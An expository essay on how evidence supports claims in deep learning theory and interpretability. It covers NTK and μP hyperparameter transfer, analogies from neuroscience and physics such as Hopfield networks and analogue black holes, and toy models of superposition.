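One way to test the bracket hypothesis further is to read the direction on code that the researcher did not use to find it. Success would rule out the possibility that the direction merely fits her original examples, but it would not show that the model uses the direction.

She can address this by testing an intervention she did not try while developing the hypothesis. If she found the direction by raising the count, she could predict what happens when she lowers it or changes it halfway through a line. A correct prediction would count against any rival mechanism that implies a different outcome.

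She could also retrain the network from different random starting weights. If the direction reappears, it was not an accident of one run. This matters for a claim about what training tends to produce, but a claim about one model can be true even if no other model works that way. She would have to decide beforehand what counts as the same direction. Simon and colleagues report that networks with different architectures and training data often seem to develop similar representations, but that the apparent similarity depends heavily on the measure used.

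Testing larger models would show whether the mechanism depends on the first model's small size, and testing later checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) would show whether it persists as training continues. Both checks turned out to matter for theories of very wide networks.

### The neural tangent kernel

The early theory in which infinitely wide networks learn no new features rests on a result in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Near its starting weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately

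f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f describes how the output changes with each weight. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

and it determines how much a training step on the example x′ alters the output for x. As width goes to infinity, with suitably scaled weights, the kernel stays constant throughout training. Theorists can then calculate what the network will learn without training it.

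In the NTK limit, features stay at their random starting values, so the limit is a poor match for networks whose success depends on learning features. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called this a "fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of practical networks. They examined networks that learn a vector for each word from the words around it. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the NTK limit, but in networks that could learn features, cities separated from states, and more clearly as width increased.

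In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) tested whether a practical network's error falls at about the same rate as the error of its infinite-width limit when both get more training data, as it should if the network is close to that limit. They trained an image network to tell dogs from horses and fitted its error to a power law, n^(−β), where n is the number of training images. The exponent β was 0.307 for the network and 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel, so halving the error takes about ten times as much data for the network and 26 times as much for the kernel.

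The gap persisted when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate and other training settings. With a fixed 4,000 training images, widening the network at first reduced its error, then raised it toward that of the infinite-width kernel. The theorem about the limit still holds, but practical networks can't be assumed to be close to the limit, which requires a width much greater than the number of training examples. They also found that the kernel kept improving through most of training, whereas earlier studies had suggested that it changes quickly and then settles.

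Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, had already found that common vision networks perform worse when researchers scale them so that their weights hardly change during training. The approximation may still suit some kinds of training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to it during fine-tuning, the shorter additional training that adapts a trained model to a task.

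### Carrying settings from narrow to wide networks

The Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) is Yang and Hu's version of the scaling that lets infinitely wide networks learn features. It is also the basis for reusing a small network's learning rate on a wider one. According to *Tensor Programs V* (2022), many other hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, should be reusable in the same way.

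The reasoning resembles a simple problem about sums. We add up n random numbers, each +1 or −1, and want to multiply the total by a constant c that makes its typical size 1. The best c is 0.1 for a hundred numbers and 0.01 for ten thousand. But if we write c = α/√n, the best α is 1 in both cases, so we can find it on the small problem and reuse it on the large one. μP does something similar for each type of layer. With the Adam optimizer, for example, it divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width.

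Yang and Hu designed μP for feature learning, so hyperparameter transfer was a use-novel prediction. In the 2022 experiments, researchers trained image networks with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten with standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP. The researchers then tuned a 13-million-parameter language model and used its settings for the 350-million-parameter BERT-large. The large model reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. When they copied the settings without μP's scaling, training failed.

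They also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model. The large model's validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a model they retrained with GPT-3's original settings. Two other differences between the models weaken this comparison as evidence for the theory. The retrained model mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the team had trained the μP model at higher numerical precision to stop it from failing. The comparison across widths was a more severe test, because it showed what happened without the proposed scaling.

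From the start, settings that control regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its data, did not transfer well, and the best spread of starting weights changed with depth. It was also unclear why the method saves any work. For it to do so, the best learning rate must stabilize at a small width, while the network's performance must keep improving at much larger widths to justify training the large model.

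### What later work found

Later research extended the prediction but cast doubt on the explanation. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have studied μP empirically in transformers with up to 10 billion parameters and adapted it to other architectures. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that, in networks without nonlinear functions, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows, and shows that this fails under standard scaling. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) shows that this convergence is not enough for useful transfer, because the best learning rate must also settle quickly compared with performance. Longer training makes this harder to ensure.

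Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, examined the assumptions behind the method. For a layer with weights W and outputs Y,

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = r × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖,

where Δ marks the change in one training step and r measures how well the change in the weights lines up with the layer's inputs, relative to the weights themselves. μP assumes that r grows with the square root of the width, and shrinks the weight updates to compensate. In language models with up to a billion parameters, this held only briefly. The ratio r soon fell to about 1 whatever the width, so μP's correction was wrong for most of training.

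Learning rates still transferred well if the researchers used a particular form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. This weight decay eventually cancelled μP's correction and kept changes in the layer's outputs similar across widths. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they could largely replace it with a longer explicit learning-rate warm-up. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise notes that μP's benefit appears mostly early in training.

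Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, traced the benefit to a different source. In the transformers they studied, μP differs from standard scaling in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. A higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, accounted for nearly all of μP's advantage. Standard scaling with this change matched μP. They also obtained reliable transfer in some networks without weight decay, which counts against the idea that weight decay is central. Their largest models had about a billion parameters, and they ran each configuration only once, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

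The prediction was risky and succeeded, but this did not confirm every assumption used to derive it. Philosophers have met this problem in astronomy, where some claims that later proved false helped to predict Neptune's position. A successful prediction can give good reason to think some part of a theory is right without showing which part. In this case, researchers learned more by removing or changing the parts one at a time.

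### The case for a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues argue that work of this kind is starting to form a quantitative theory, which they call learning mechanics. They point to solvable simplified networks, infinite limits, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters, and patterns that recur across architectures and datasets. They expect the theory to describe aggregate quantities during training, such as a network's error, much as physics describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

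One of their examples comes close to Worrall's ideal. When a single weight w is trained with error ½aw², where a is the curvature, each step at learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa, so w swings ever more widely if a exceeds 2/η. In real networks trained on all their data at every step, the greatest curvature tends to rise and then hover near 2/η, which is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01. Researchers observed this pattern before they could explain why training stays there instead of diverging, but the value 2/η follows from the learning rate alone, with no parameter to fit. The initial rise in curvature is still unexplained for realistic networks.

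Skeptics object that decades of effort have produced no such theory. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks are recent and easy to experiment on, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. A second objection is that the systems that theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. Simon and colleagues accept that reaching such models will take considerable time, but argue that partial theories are already useful, as with hyperparameter transfer. This is a fair defense of the theory's usefulness but weaker evidence that the partial theories will combine into one, and the later findings about μP show that a useful rule can rest on a partly mistaken explanation.

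Much of the program also depends on the belief that a practical network roughly approximates an infinite one, which nobody has proved or even stated precisely. Simon and colleagues say a general benefit of finite size would refute this belief if researchers couldn't obtain the benefit in any other way. The image networks that got worse with width aren't clear evidence of such a benefit, because they used the scaling that freezes features in the limit. Under μP, a small GPT-3-style transformer kept improving as researchers widened it from 256 to 32,768, except during one brief stretch of training.

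There is also a risk that a theory's supporters list only its successes. A better test would be a quantity that the theory must predict correctly and that nobody can adjust afterwards. Simon and colleagues propose the exponents of the power laws by which large models' error falls as they gain parameters, data and computing power. Researchers routinely measure these exponents. There are several competing explanations for them, including one based on superposition, but no framework can yet reliably calculate the exponents in advance for realistic networks and data. Fitting a curve to the measured errors would not pass this test, because the exponent would then be a free parameter.

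## What an analogy with brains or physics can support

Interpretability researchers often borrow expectations from better-studied fields. Neuroscientists have spent decades recording from brain circuits and damaging them, and physicists can calculate how large collections of interacting parts behave. An analogy with either field can yield definite predictions about a neural network, but whether it also gives a reason to believe them depends on what connects the network to the brain or physical system.

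### The parts of an analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets fits this form. Earth orbits the sun, has a moon, turns on its axis and supports life. Mars shares the first three features. Nobody had observed life there, but Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that Mars might support life too.

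Hesse called the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations. Vertical relations, such as any causal connection between having a moon and supporting life, hold within a column. Reid's table has strong horizontal relations but weak vertical ones, because it doesn't show which of Earth's properties, if any, make it habitable.

John Maynard Keynes had already named the kinds of row. Known similarities make up the positive analogy and known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source whose counterparts in the target nobody has yet checked. An argument from analogy picks a neutral row and predicts how it will turn out. For brains and artificial networks, part of the table might look like this:

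| Brain (source) | Artificial network (target) | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Many specialized processes share a channel | In a transformer, many components read from and add to the residual stream | Positive |
| Some cells respond selectively, for example to faces | Some units respond selectively, for example to one kind of object | Positive |
| Loops of activity sustain a signal | In a transformer, a signal passes once from the first layer to the last | Negative |
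| Connections keep changing during life | Weights stay fixed after training | Negative |
| A group of cells can carry information without its selective members | Unknown until someone tests it | Neutral at first |
| Behavior can recover after damage | Unknown until someone tests it | Neutral at first |

### Which similarities count

Counting the correspondences between two domains does not show how good an analogy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

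Hesse therefore required the vertical relations to be causal. She also required a material analogy, meaning that the two systems share observable similarities and not just a mathematical form. Both demands are probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. He did not know what caused them, but he had good reason to suspect that pointed rods would attract lightning too, and he ended his list by calling for an experiment to find out.

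Paul Bartha's more flexible account starts with a causal, explanatory, functional or statistical relation within the source. The known similarities must be relevant to that relation, and no known difference may remove something essential to it. If an analogy meets both requirements, its conclusion is plausible enough to investigate.

Under these requirements, the same table can support one conclusion but not another. A transformer has no loops within a pass. This does little to weaken an inference from the brain that many of the transformer's components can read an intermediate result, because later layers can still read what earlier layers wrote. But it is a critical difference if the inference is that the network sustains and rebroadcasts the result as a brain does.

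John Norton doubts that any such scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that each refinement leaves gaps, which people fill with their own judgment. In his view, an inference by analogy is good when particular facts support it. Galileo saw dark patches on the moon move as mountain shadows do on Earth, and inferred that the moon has mountains. The inference was good because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows in both places. The moon's dark plains also resembled seas, but no comparable fact supported the conclusion that they contained water.

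Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal formula but objects that researchers often start without the connecting fact and use the analogy to find it. Most comparisons between brains and networks are like this. No established law determines which properties of one must appear in the other, so the comparison can suggest a shared principle but can't rely on one for support.

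### Selective cells and selective units

When neuroscientists found neurons that respond to particular things, such as faces, some proposed that these neurons explained how the brain represents objects. Neuroscientists later turned to information that many neurons carry jointly. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read the details of a task from a population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones.

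Researchers studying image-recognition networks similarly found units that respond to recognizable objects, then discovered that a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance for the task. For example, let c measure how catlike an image is and d how doglike, and suppose one unit has activation c + d and another has c − d. Neither is selective for cats, but a later layer can recover c by halving their sum. A third unit might respond only to cats and still have no effect, because the next layer multiplies its activation by zero.

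Selective units do sometimes matter, since in another study changing units with recognizable meanings altered a network's behavior. The evidence about which units matter came from experiments on the networks, and no brain recording could have supplied it. Hu and colleagues draw the parallel in hindsight and don't report that the brain research prompted the network experiments, though it would have been a good reason to run them.

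### Damage and recovery

Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once. If researchers destroy the region permanently, the birds sing badly for a while and then recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so its immediate effect does not isolate the region's own role in singing.

They compare this with self-repair, the compensation that can follow when an attention head in a transformer is ablated. The amount of self-repair varies with the input. The resemblance is loose, because the bird recovers over time, whereas the transformer compensates within a single forward pass, with its weights unchanged. Sudden silencing can also make a brain region look more important than it is, while self-repair can make an attention head look less important than it is. A researcher who discounted immediate effects because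 of the finch results would therefore underestimate the head's importance even more.

The analogy does support the more general lesson that the effect of an intervention depends partly on how the rest of the system responds. Only ablation experiments on transformers could show that self-repair happens in them, and how much.

Research on mice offers a more specific idea for an experiment. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a motor area prepare for it. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly returned, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

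A researcher who suspects that two attention heads can compensate for each other could ablate each alone and then both together. If the separate ablations lower accuracy by 2 and 3 points but the joint ablation lowers it by 40, each head probably compensates for the loss of the other. An analogy with experiments on mice can suggest this comparison, but the measurements have to come from the network.

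### Memory as a phase transition

Analogies with physics can predict exact numbers. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network of N units, each in state +1 or −1. To store p patterns, the network uses the weights

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ for i ≠ j,

where ξᵢ is the state of unit i in a given pattern and the sum runs over all p patterns. Given a damaged copy of one pattern, each unit repeatedly switches to match the sign of its weighted input, until the network settles, ideally on the original.

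The network has the same energy formula as a simple model of a magnet:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ.

A unit's state sᵢ corresponds to the direction of an atom's magnetism, a weight to how strongly two atoms interact, and random noise in the units to temperature. When the network stores many random patterns, its weights resemble the disordered interactions in a magnetic material called a spin glass.

In 1985, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the theory of spin glasses to calculate how many patterns a large, noise-free network of N units can store. They found a phase transition at about 0.138N patterns, so a network of 1,000 units should store about 138. Just below this limit, the network recalls a pattern with fewer than 2 percent of its units wrong, but recall collapses just above it. Hopfield had estimated the limit at about 0.15N from simulations with 30 and 100 units.

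The calculation had no free parameter, so its agreement with these earlier simulations is good evidence for it. The analogy provided only the method, though it was unusually secure because Hopfield had designed a network that follows the magnet's equations.

A transformer trained on text does not meet the assumptions behind the Hopfield network's storage limit of about 0.138 patterns per neuron. Its units can take many values, and its weights need not be symmetric, so we can't use that limit to estimate how many facts a language model can store. Someone who describes a sudden improvement in such a model as a phase transition needs to say which quantity jumps, which quantity drives the jump and where the jump should occur, and then measure it.

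### The wrong account with the right numbers

The physicists who compared atoms with tuning forks also had a numerical prediction. An ideal vibrating string produces the frequencies

fₙ = nf₁ for n = 1, 2, 3, …,

so the ratio between any two of them is a ratio of whole numbers. Around 1870, George Stokes suggested that something similar might explain the spectral lines of hydrogen. According to *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, George Stoney found in 1871 that some of the lines did have frequencies in whole-number ratios, but the numbers involved were 20, 27 and 32, and many of the other expected lines were missing.

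The ratios themselves were accurate. In 1885, Johann Balmer found a formula for hydrogen's visible lines, which makes their frequencies proportional to

1/4 − 1/n² for n = 3, 4, 5, ….

For n = 3, 4 and 6, this gives 20/144, 27/144 and 32/144, exactly the ratios Stoney found. For n = 5 it gives 30.24/144, which does not fit his series. The formula reflects jumps between an atom's energy levels, so the lines were not harmonics.

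Stoney's numbers were right, but they only weakly supported the acoustic account, because he was free to choose the fundamental frequency f₁ and almost any three frequencies come close to whole-number ratios if the whole numbers can be large. The missing lines also counted against the account from the start. A table of similarities between a network and a physical system can mislead in the same way if it leaves out predictions that failed.

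### The dispute over black holes in the laboratory

Philosophers have argued in detail about whether experiments on a source can confirm a claim about a target that nobody can test. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit thermal radiation with temperature

T = ħκ/2π,

where κ is the strength of gravity at the horizon, the boundary from which light can't escape, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and the units make the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. For the black holes that astronomers can detect, this radiation would be millions of times colder than the background radiation that fills space, so it is far too faint to observe.

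In 1981, William Unruh proposed studying fluids instead. If water drains faster than sound travels through it past a certain point, sound from below that point can't escape back up. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole. For a suitable flow, the equations for sound have the same form as Hawking's equations for light, and κ becomes the rate at which the flow speed changes at the horizon. In 2016, Jeff Steinhauer reported evidence of the corresponding sound radiation in a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas that behaves much like a fluid.

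Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that detecting the effect in several kinds of dumb hole could confirm Hawking radiation in black holes. Their argument needs four premises:

- The model of the fluid describes the fluid.
- Hawking's model describes black holes.
- The two models have the same mathematical form.
- The fluid shows the effect.

Few people dispute the first and third premises, and critics grant the fourth for the sake of argument. The premise about black holes is harder to defend, because if physicists trace the escaping radiation back to the horizon, its wavelength shrinks below the Planck length, where they expect Hawking's model to fail. The fluid model has a similar problem, because it treats the fluid as continuous but includes sound waves shorter than the distance between molecules.

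Dardashti and his coauthors respond by appealing to universality, meaning that a phenomenon does not depend on what a system is made of. Metals and fluids, for instance, can share a critical exponent, a number that describes how they behave near a phase transition. In 2005, Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed that under certain conditions the small-scale physics hardly affects Hawking radiation, in black holes or in fluids. Finding the effect in water, condensates and optical materials would suggest that it does not depend on the material, and so that black holes should have it too.

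Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question. They argue that the experiments can confirm that anything Hawking's model accurately describes will radiate, but not that the model accurately describes black holes. They also point out that Unruh and Schützhold's conditions include a preferred frame of reference at tiny scales, which other experiments have made unlikely.

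### The probabilistic version

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, use a weaker premise. Let X be the claim that small-scale physics does not significantly affect the radiation, M the claim that Hawking's model is adequate for black holes, and E a positive laboratory result. If E bears on M only through X, then

P(M | E) = P(M | X)P(X | E) + P(M | not X)P(not X | E).

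For example, let X have a probability of 0.5, and let M have a probability of 0.7 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false, so that M also starts at 0.5. If an experiment succeeds with probability 0.8 when X is true and 0.4 when it is false, one success raises X to 0.67 and M to 0.57. Successes in three different materials raise M to 0.66. No number of experiments can raise M above 0.7, because that is its probability when X is certain. Dardashti and colleagues call this limit saturation and say that even a very wide range of such experiments would not be conclusive.

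They also prove that an experiment provides less evidence about black holes when physicists are already confident about the fundamental physics of the material, because a success they expected hardly changes the probability of X.

The disagreement is now about whether X makes M more probable. Crowther and colleagues object that anyone who assumes it does has already assumed, with some probability, that black holes belong in the same class as the fluids. If M had a probability of 0.5 whether or not X were true, a thousand successful experiments would leave that probability at 0.5.

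*Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* illustrates the problem with two boxes of coins. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether to fill both boxes with coins biased toward heads or both with coins biased toward tails. Tossing a coin from one box then gives evidence about the coins in the other, but only because the same toss decided what went into both. Physicists who use fluids to study black holes would need some other reason to think that the two match.

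### Attempts at a middle position

Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, accept part of the criticism. Nobody knows whether black holes meet the conditions of Unruh and Schützhold's result, so results from more fluids are weak evidence about black holes. Field (2021), in *Putting theory in its place*, also notes that universality arguments for Hawking radiation seem unconvincing compared with the better-established ones in physics.

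But Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, think Crowther and colleagues' objection would rule out too much. Galileo had not independently confirmed that light travels in straight lines on the moon, yet the shadows he saw still supported his claim that the moon has mountains. They propose relying on similarities that physicists can recognize without Hawking's model. Black holes and dumb holes both have stable horizons, and both involve waves with a maximum speed that small-scale physics might disturb. They think these similarities let a successful experiment slightly raise confidence in Hawking radiation, but that strong confirmation would require something like direct observation.

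This middle position seems the most reasonable. Every inference from one system to another, including from mice to people, assumes some connection between them, so that assumption can't by itself be a fatal mistake. But the connection needs its own evidence, and more experiments on the source system can't substitute for it. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) suggests looking for that evidence through independent lines of inductive reasoning.

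### When researchers can open the target

Crowther and colleagues say the problem arises because nobody can test a black hole. By contrast, physicists can test both a swinging pendulum and a certain electrical circuit, so they know that both obey the equations of a simple oscillator and can use one to learn about the other.

Most neural networks, like a pendulum, can be tested directly. A researcher who gets an idea from the brain can look for the mechanism in the network and intervene on it, and after that no longer needs the analogy as evidence. If several networks share the mechanism, an experiment on one also provides some evidence about similar networks that nobody has examined.

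Outside researchers can't inspect a closed model's weights, so they have to study open models instead. Neel Nanda's team studied Qwen and reproduced many, but not all, of Anthropic's results for Claude. If findings carry over only partly between two transformers, there is even less reason to assume without testing that findings about brains apply to transformers.

### Models that do not exist yet

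Nobody can examine a model before it is trained. According to Sterrett, in *Experimentation on Analogue Models*, physical models are especially useful when the target does not yet exist. Nineteenth-century shipbuilders had this problem, and the engineer William Froude solved part of it with the number

F = v/√(lg),

where v is a ship's speed, l the length of its hull and g the acceleration due to gravity. If a model and a full-sized ship have the same F, the resistance they meet from waves and eddies is proportional to the cube of their lengths. To predict this resistance for a 100-meter ship traveling at 10 meters per second, an engineer can tow a 4-meter model at 2 meters per second and multiply the result by 25³, or 15,625.

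The method works because a well-tested law covers both the model and the ship. For some properties of neural networks, such as a good learning rate, researchers have scaling rules that serve a similar purpose but are less well established. They have no comparable rule for predicting which features or algorithms a larger network will learn.

Medical researchers use analogies even when they have no exact law to rely on. Spinal muscular atrophy is a human disease in which motor neurons die because of mutations in the gene SMN1. People have a second gene, SMN2, that partly makes up for the loss. Mice have only one such gene and never develop the disease naturally, so researchers delete one copy of it and alter the other to resemble human SMN2. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* argues that experiments on these mice probably provide some confirmation of claims about people, because the two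 species share much of their genetics and the researchers reproduced the relevant mechanism.

The nearest equivalent for a future language model is probably a smaller model with the same architecture, kind of data and training method. It is a much better source for the analogy than a brain, but the future model may still develop a mechanism that the smaller one lacks. Unlike a distant black hole, the future model can be tested once its developers have trained it. They can write down beforehand which mechanism they expect and what should happen when they alter it, then test this on the finished model.

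## What a toy network can show about a large one: the case of superposition

A toy network has much more in common with a language model than a brain or a magnet does. Both are neural networks trained in the same kind of way, so researchers often expect what they find in one to hold in the other. A prominent example is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Small networks can do this, and much interpretability research assumes that large ones do too.

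### The transfer argument

An argument from a toy network to its target needs three premises:

- In the toy network, certain conditions produce a mechanism.
- The target meets those conditions.
- Nothing that the toy network leaves out would prevent the mechanism in the target or put another in its place.

If all three premises are true, the mechanism probably occurs in the target. Experiments on the toy network can establish only the first. Suppose a researcher gives the premises probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.6 and treats them as independent. The probability that all three hold is about 0.40, and more toy experiments could raise it only to 0.42, by making the first premise certain. The mechanism might still occur in the target for some other reason, but the toy network would not be evidence for that.

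The conditions for superposition are roughly that the data contain more useful features than the network has dimensions, each feature is rarely present, and the network represents features as directions and reads them back through a nonlinear function. The toy networks leave out most of a language model's layers, the task of predicting text, and usually the correlations between features.

Researchers can support the premises about the target by de-idealization, which means replacing the toy's false assumptions with more realistic ones and checking whether the mechanism still works. For instance, if it still works when real text replaces artificial data, they learn that text has suitable statistics and that its correlations do not prevent the mechanism from working.

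Researchers can also check whether a mechanism is robust by building several toy networks with different false assumptions. A mechanism that appears in all of them probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions, but it may depend on an assumption that all the networks share. For example, if every toy network receives a ready-made list of features, their agreement does not show that a language model has such a list.

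### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress a list of n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers and then rebuild the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each entry of x is a feature, because the researchers generated the data and could declare what the features were. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The columns of W are the features' directions, and b is a list of offsets called biases. Training minimizes the average of

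L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i matters.

Without the ReLU, the network represented only the m most important features, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it still represented only those m when features were always present, but it represented more as features became sparser.

When Elhage and colleagues put five equally important features into two dimensions, with each present 5 percent of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. If each direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, then WᵀWx consists of the cosines of these angles:

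(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

The last four entries are interference. The ReLU sets the two entries of −0.81 to zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two entries of 0.31 but also lowers the correct entry to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening its directions. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the output is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Weaker signals still lose accuracy. For example, an input of 0.5 comes out as about 0.28.

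The arrangement can fail badly when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, the same network outputs zero for both and 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent but lies between them. When each feature is present 5 percent of the time, only about 2 percent of inputs contain two or more features, while 20 percent contain exactly one. If each feature were present half the time, 81 percent of inputs would contain at least two, and the pentagon would be a poor choice.

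### An abrupt change

Elhage and colleagues studied the transition with two features and a single dimension. The network can give the dimension to one feature and ignore the other, or represent both by pointing them in opposite directions. If the features are equally important and each is present with probability p = 1 − S, ignoring one and always guessing its average value gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension causes errors only when both features are present, and the expected error is p²/3. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.031 for ignoring a feature and 0.003 for sharing. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, where the better arrangement switches abruptly from sharing to ignoring as p increases. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and the networks they trained showed similarly sharp boundaries.

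Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, leaving out the biases, and found another arrangement. When both features are important and often present, the network may represent them in nearly the same direction, without distinguishing between them.

With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the network arranged the directions into opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension as

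Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 0.4, which is two dimensions divided among five features.

Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research independently reproduced many of these results, so there is little doubt about what happens in the toy network. But the Redwood team found that the boundaries between arrangements looked quite different when they replaced ReLU with other nonlinear functions. So even if superposition carries over to a language model, it may begin at a different level of sparsity.

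### What the authors expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected real networks to show superposition and to mix neurons that respond to one feature with neurons that respond to several. They were much less sure about the geometry and how the features moved during training. The regular shapes seemed "too elegant to be true", and they thought the shapes might be partly specific to the toy network.

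*Toy Models of Superposition* describes its toy model's agreement with four observations about larger networks as the model's "best validation." The observations are that polysemantic neurons exist, often share a layer with neurons that have one clear meaning, become more common in the later layers of the image network Inception v1, and seem to be extremely common in the first block of neurons in transformer language models.

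This is weak support. The superposition hypothesis was proposed to explain polysemantic neurons, so their existence is not a use-novel prediction. The other patterns fit the toy model only if features are rarer where neurons are more polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues gave plausible reasons why features might be rarer late in an image network and early in a language model, but did not measure how rare they were. Without that measurement, the toy model is compatible with a trend in either direction.

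They also made a riskier prediction about mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks at a time. Such a model can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, so it should have less need for neurons to share features. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in one such model have a single main role, which fits this prediction, but Cammarata's preliminary audits of a model without expert blocks gave similar results. The two studies used different measures, so a fair test would apply one measure to matched models of both kinds.

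### Does a language model meet the conditions?

The condition that features are directions has passed at least one risky test. Researchers trained a small transformer on the moves of the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations with a small nonlinear network but not with a linear one, which seemed to count against the idea. Chris Olah, an author of the toy model paper by Elhage and colleagues, suggested that the transformer might still represent the board linearly, in terms of different features. Neel Nanda reports in a comment published with that paper that it does. The transformer tracks which squares belong to the player whose turn it is and which belong to the opponent, rather than which are black and which are white. When Nanda changed the activations along the directions for these features, the model played moves that were legal on the altered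 board.

Olah's suggestion went against the evidence of the time, which makes its success more impressive. But Olah did not say what the alternative features were, so a failed search would not have refuted the suggestion. The result also concerns only one small transformer.

Language models evidently have some very rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models contain information about people whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. But nobody can calculate how often each feature is present, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Elhage and colleagues left estimating the pattern of these frequencies as an open problem.

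There is better evidence that a language model has room for superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, under reasonable assumptions about sparsity, the number of features one layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, and later layers can still read them easily. Elhage and colleagues had derived a limit that grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Their limit assumes that a fixed fraction of all features is present at once, so adding features adds interference, whereas exponential growth requires the number present at once to stay small. Both results concern capacity, and a layer may store fewer features than it could.

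### Replacing artificial features with words

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) removed one of the toy's least realistic assumptions, that features occur independently. They divided Wikipedia text into 1.8 million chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. They treated each word as a feature and trained the network with the same equation as before.

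Interference was often useful in this network. Suppose the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.7 and its dot product with the direction for "December" is 0.3. If both words occur, the output for "Christmas" is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the overlap makes up for the shorter direction. If only "December" occurs, the output for "Christmas" is 0.3 when it should be 0, but a negative bias and the ReLU can remove this error. Giving related words similar directions can therefore help the network, whereas directions in the original toy model were usually as far apart as possible.

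Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement mainly when the network had few dimensions or when weight decay favored short directions. Related words then formed clusters, and the months of the year formed a circle. Researchers had already found clusters and circles in real language models, and the original toy's regular shapes did not explain them. Superposition therefore still occurred with realistic data, but without much of the original toy's specific geometry.

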